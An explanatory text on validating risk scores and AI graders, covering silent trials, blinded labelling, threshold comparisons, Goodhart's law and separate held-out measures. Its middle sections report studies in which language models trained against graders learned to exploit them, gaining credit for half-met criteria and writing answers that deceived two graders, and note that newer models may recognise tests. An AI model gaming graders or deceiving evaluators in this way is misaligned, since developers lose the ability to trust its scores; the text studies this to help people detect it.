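In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. On images set aside from the original data, its area under the ROC curve was 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys, where the predictions did not affect care, the area was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney. Most of the drop came from a change in file format from JPEG to PNG. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the area to about 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

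The outcome in this trial was whether surgeons operated. Hiding the scores kept the model from influencing that decision, but the outcome still reflected the surgeons' judgement. A silent trial also can't show whether people decide better with the score.

A silent trial is acceptable when the existing safeguards stay in place and nobody yet knows whether the tool helps. It is harder to justify if the tool might spot an urgent danger that everyone else has missed, so the team should decide beforehand who will see extreme scores and how to count those items. The trial also needs enough defects to estimate sensitivity precisely. With 100 defects in 10,000 changes, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a 95% interval of 71% to 87%. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, healthcare has no formal guidance for silent trials and researchers report them in different ways, so a team should state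 exactly who could see the scores.

### Getting labels from a live score

Once the tool is live, the simplest remedy is to label flagged items before anyone repairs them. The team saves the original version of each change, and a labeller who can't see the score decides whether that version is defective. All 80 caught defects then stay in the records. This takes little effort and is nearly always acceptable, although an urgent repair shouldn't wait for the label. It works for faults that are already present, such as a missing permission check, but not for forecasts, because no one can examine a treated patient and tell whether sepsis would have developed without treatment.

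The team also has to keep reviewing a random sample of unflagged changes, since the earlier estimate of misses applies only to the batch it came from. This is acceptable wherever reviewers have the time and the items aren't too private to open. The sample should include anything the tool discards, so the team needs a log of those items. Kwon points out that a code-review tool can raise its precision by dropping doubtful findings, and the real defects among them never appear in its error rate.

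The team can measure the flag's effect without adding risk by comparing changes that score just above and just below the threshold. The two groups are almost equally risky, but only those above it get a flag. If 1.8% of the changes just below cause harm and 0.4% of those just above do, the flag is probably preventing most of the harm near the threshold. With 500 changes on each side, that is 9 harms against 2. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so the team would have to combine several batches. The method fails if authors can revise a change until its score falls below the threshold, as some probably did in Meta's trial of warnings, so the team should use each change's first score. It also doesn't measure the flag's effect on changes far from the threshold.

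The most direct remedy is random pass-through, in which the team lets a few randomly chosen flagged items proceed. If it does this with 10% of the 575 flags, about 8 more defects reach users. Under the earlier assumptions about time, that adds roughly 340 hours of work, after subtracting the reviews it saves. Multiplying the 8 defects by ten correctly estimates that 80 more would reach users if every flagged item went through, but the 95% interval runs from about 35 to 158. Pass-through therefore suits tools whose misses do little damage, such as spam filters. It would be indefensible for a release gate, because the developer would be releasing a model it believes to be dangerous.

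A gentler version withholds the score at random but keeps the ordinary review, as the clerks did in Dane County. Ansari and colleagues warn that even this is hard to justify once staff rely on the tool and it has become part of standard care.

### Training against the score

In the cases so far, the people acting on the score wanted to remove defects. Developers can also train or tune a system to get better scores, which makes the score itself the goal.

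*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that patterns in monetary data often broke down after policymakers began to use them to guide policy. Goodhart's law is named after him, but the familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is Marilyn Strathern's. Goodhart's own point is narrower and more useful here. Low scores may go with sound code among changes that nobody wrote to get a low score, but this relationship can break when people start aiming for low scores. It is most likely to break if there is an easier way to lower the score than removing the defect.

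Selecting a model by its score can weaken the relationship between the score and the true risk, even without any training. Suppose 20 versions of a model each produce harmful replies in 0.3% of conversations, and a developer tests each one on 10,000 conversations with a perfect grader. By chance, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 0.2%. If the developer picks that version and reports its score, the reported rate will be about a third lower than the true rate. A fresh test of the same version would typically give a rate of about 0.3%.

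Training applies much stronger pressure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. A grader checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the training rewarded the model for each criterion the grader judged it had met. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. A separate panel of three frontier models from different companies played no part in the training.

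Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. Among the criteria that the grader newly credited at each stage of training, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A typical mistake was to credit an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the model improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. Its score from the weak grader kept rising, so a developer watching only that score would have seen no reason to stop training.

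With the stronger grader, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine, and HealthBench results kept improving. But the list of criteria was still incomplete. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged using the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers covered more points but were longer and less accurate.

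The panel was also made up of language models, and the researchers ran each training setup only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The pattern is more certain because it appeared in both subjects and in larger models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, finds that a grader's random errors mostly slow training down, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may ruin the training, even if they are rare at first. A low error rate before training is therefore weak evidence that a grader will stay reliable during training. Screening the training data also has limits, since Anthropic found in October 2026 that passing a safety screen did not guarantee that the data was harmless.

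### A measure kept out of training

The HealthBench results were informative because nobody had trained the model on HealthBench. To keep a measure separate in this way, a developer has to pay for a second set of labels or graders and give up training data that might have improved the model. In return, the developer can tell whether a better score reflects a better model, which the training score can't show however many conversations it covers.

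If the separate measure reveals that a model gives dangerous medical advice, the developer should still fix the fault. The developer can use new examples of the fault to do this, then test the result on items that neither the model nor its developers have seen. The measure that found the fault is then no longer a valid test, at least for that fault, and needs replacing.

Repeated testing also makes a measure less valid. Suppose a test catches 80% of bad models, and a developer makes a trivial adjustment after each failure and tries again. If each result is independent, a bad model has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The developer should report how many times it ran the test. Ideally, a separate team keeps the test items, records every use and tells the developer only whether the model passed.

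A separate grader can also be less independent than it looks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against one grader and evaluated them with another. Some models learned to write answers that deceived both graders. The researchers had trained the first grader on the second's verdicts and reasoning, so the two probably shared weaknesses. A better separate measure relies on a different kind of evidence, such as blinded human labels or incidents in real use.

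### When to validate again

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. Some events should prompt a new check immediately.

| Event | What may have changed | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| New grader | Sensitivity and specificity | Run the old and new graders on the same labelled items |
| Changed prompt | Sensitivity and specificity | Repeat the labelled items and the planted defects |
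| New population | Error rates, base rate and the meaning of a defect | Label a fresh random sample |
| Shifted base rate | Precision and the best threshold | Estimate the new rate and recalculate both |
| New generation of the scored model | The kinds of defect and how visible they are | Label the new model's own outputs |

A vendor can replace the model behind a grader without changing its name, so the team should record the exact version and rerun a fixed set of labelled items regularly. Small changes to the input also matter, as the kidney images showed.

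The need to revalidate a grader is easy to overlook when a new generation of the scored model arrives, because the grader itself hasn't changed. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing. A newer model may also recognise more of the tests.

Waiting for live results to get worse is risky. Simulations in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) suggest that a tool's deterioration can take longer to detect when staff trust the tool too much. Giving the score a fixed expiry date, such as six months after its last validation, protects against changes that nobody noticed.

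### What goes in a validation report

A validation report should let a reader who distrusts the team check each step from the definition of a defect to the decision. For graders used in training, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the grader's version, both error rates measured at the start and end of training, and results from an independent measure. A report on the running example needs more kinds of evidence. The entries below are illustrative.

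| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Ordering the queue for human review |
| Defect definition | A change that can make users lose data or service in normal use |
| Label source | Two engineers who can't see the score label the original version; outages reported separately |
| Sampling plan | All 575 flagged changes and a random 500 of the 9,425 others |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 81% (43% to 99%); specificity 95% |
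| Base rate in use | About 1% (0.8% to 1.9%), giving a precision of 13.9% (11% to 17%) |
| Baselines beaten | 80 defects caught, against 6 for a random 575 changes and 20 for the largest 575 |
| Planted defects | Flagged 70 of 100 defective copies and 20 of 100 harmless ones |
| Effect on decisions | Reviewers catch 80% of planted defects with the score and 75% without it |
| Expiry conditions | Six months, or any event in the table above |

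Reviewers who start with the flagged changes find far more defects than they would by reading at random or in order of size, so this evidence supports the intended use. But sensitivity could be as low as 43%, which is too low to justify letting unflagged changes skip review. Before using the score that way, a team would have to label several thousand more unflagged changes.
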